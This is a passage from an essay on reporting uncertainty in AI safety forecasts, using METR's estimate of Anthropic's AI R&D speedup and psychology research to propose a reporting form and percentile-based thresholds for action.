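Safety policies rely on words such as "plausible" and "substantially". Defining such words has a limited effect on how people read them. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported a study of how people in 24 countries read sentences from climate reports. The reports define "very likely" as at least 90%, but readers tended to give it a probability closer to 50%. Their answers were closer to the definitions when the numbers appeared next to the words.

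In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether publishing a range makes people trust an estimate less. Their five experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people. Readers who saw a numerical range recognized that the figure was uncertain but trusted it only slightly less. A vague verbal warning that the true number could be higher or lower reduced trust more. Most of the experiments used fairly dull facts such as unemployment figures, so readers may react more strongly when a company has a large financial interest in the answer.

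A bare range also lets readers assume that the values they prefer are the most likely. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2017 that people's political outlook affected which values in a range they considered most likely, and that describing the shape of the distribution reduced this effect. Readers could similarly take "1.3 to 3" to mean mostly above or mostly below 2, depending on whether they want AI development to pause or continue.

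The most useful number for a decision at a threshold may be the probability of crossing it. In experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, published in 2012, participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze untreated. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature. They also kept more trust in the forecast when it turned out to be wrong. The participants had an advantage over AI regulators, though, because they made the decision many times and saw the result each time.

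Readers of METR's assessment had no such probability, and some presented its range more formally than METR had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarized the range as "CI ~1.3x-3x", although METR had said only that neither figure would surprise it. The Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), began with "around twice as quickly" and left out the range, but it described METR's caveats and the disagreements within METR's team.

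### A form for the report

A forecast near a threshold could include six items. The table fills them in for the rate of progress at Anthropic, using public information from METR and Anthropic.

| Item | Entry for October 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and interval | About 2; range 1.3 to 3, with no stated probability | More than half a year of one person's work |
| Uncertainties included and left out | The index's interval includes errors in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models, the distribution of task difficulty and the gap between benchmarks and real work | Some loss of commercial secrecy |
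| Results under rival models | 1.1 to 2.9 with other assumptions about the tasks; 1.4 with all developers' models | A few more calculations |
| One-sided bound where a test has a ceiling | At least 1.5 in the main analysis of the index; the upper end is less reliable because the benchmarks are close to saturated | Harder tests, if anyone wants an upper limit |
| Past coverage | No record | Years of keeping and scoring forecasts |
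| Percentile that triggers action | None | Less discretion for the company, and some unnecessary safeguards |

METR could have completed the first row by adding a probability to its range. Readers need one to judge how likely values away from the center are. The chance that progress is more than three times as fast as before is 10% if the range is an 80% interval, and 2.5% if it is a 95% interval. METR may have left the probability out because any percentage would have been a guess and would have made its judgement look calculated, but a sentence explaining that the probability is a judgement would deal with most of that objection.

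Commercial secrecy makes it harder here to list what an interval leaves out. METR notes that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. An outside reviewer who has seen everything can still say how much the secret evidence matters. For example, METR could publish the interval it would have given from the public evidence alone, next to the one it gave after seeing the rest. Readers would learn how far the redacted evidence moved the estimate without learning what that evidence was. Anthropic might object that even this reveals too much, but it already let METR publish the conclusion.

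Running rival models takes little effort, and in this case their results are more informative than the interval. The 95% interval on the index, 1.5 to 2.8, appears to exclude the 1.4 that METR got by adding other developers' models. But the analyst decides which rivals to include, so someone who wants a low figure can add models that produce one. The range of results also has no probabilities attached. Agreeing on the list of models before seeing the results prevents the worst cherry-picking, although nobody can list a model they have not thought of.

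When models score near the top of a test, the forecast has no useful upper limit, so a rule based on the upper end requires action whatever the true rate is. Developers could reasonably complain that the rule penalizes them for the evaluators' failure to write harder tests. But developers have much more money than evaluators, and the rule would give them a reason to pay for better evidence, as NASA's old limit for astronauts did for NASA. Without such a rule, a saturated test can work in the developer's favor, because it no longer shows how much the models have improved.

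Nobody can score METR's estimate directly, because no one will ever observe the true speedup. Forecasters can instead score predictions of results they will observe, such as the index scores of the next three models. The little evidence so far is not encouraging. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7, before METR arrived at 1.9. Part of the rise came from adding newer models and ones that Anthropic had not released, so these are not all failed forecasts of the same number. The AI Futures Project's August distributions had also given little probability to a speedup this large. Forecasters' methods may change before they have a long record, but even a short record would show whether their intervals need to be wider.

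The percentile that triggers action should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If a safeguard costs C, and going without it after crossing the threshold causes a loss of L, the company should adopt it when the chance of having crossed exceeds C/L. If L is ten times C, the company should act at a 10% chance, which means comparing the 90th percentile of the estimate with the threshold. If we treat 1.3 to 3 as a 90% interval, the 90th percentile is 2.7, well above the threshold of 2. If C is almost as large as L, the company should wait until it is nearly certain that it has crossed.

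The right percentile depends on the action. Keeping better logs of what AI agents do inside the company is cheap, so it could start when the 95th percentile reaches 2. Delaying a model for six months costs far more, so a company might wait until the median reaches 2. A regulator that counts the harm to everyone will use a larger L than a company that counts only its own losses, and so will choose a higher percentile, which is a good reason not to leave the choice entirely to the company. Anyone who sets C and L will be making rough guesses.

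As with radiation limits, a rule that fixes the percentile also has to fix which uncertainties count. For AI forecasts, it has to fix the baseline too, and ideally someone outside the company should do the calculation. The company would also need a way to correct real mistakes in the definition, as Anthropic says it was doing in July. An outside body could approve such changes, or the company could apply them only to later models.

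The alternative is to wait for clearer evidence, which can take a long time near a threshold. If the true figure is 2.2, an interval centered there would have to extend less than a factor of 1.1 on either side for its lower end to exceed 2. METR's range extends a factor of about 1.5 on either side. If all the error came from sampling, narrowing the range that much would take about 19 times as much independent evidence, and the rate of progress would probably change before anyone could collect it. A rule based on the 90th percentile, with an interval as wide as METR's, would have required action once the central estimate passed about 1.4. If Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 measured the same rate, the rule would have applied six weeks before METR published its assessment.
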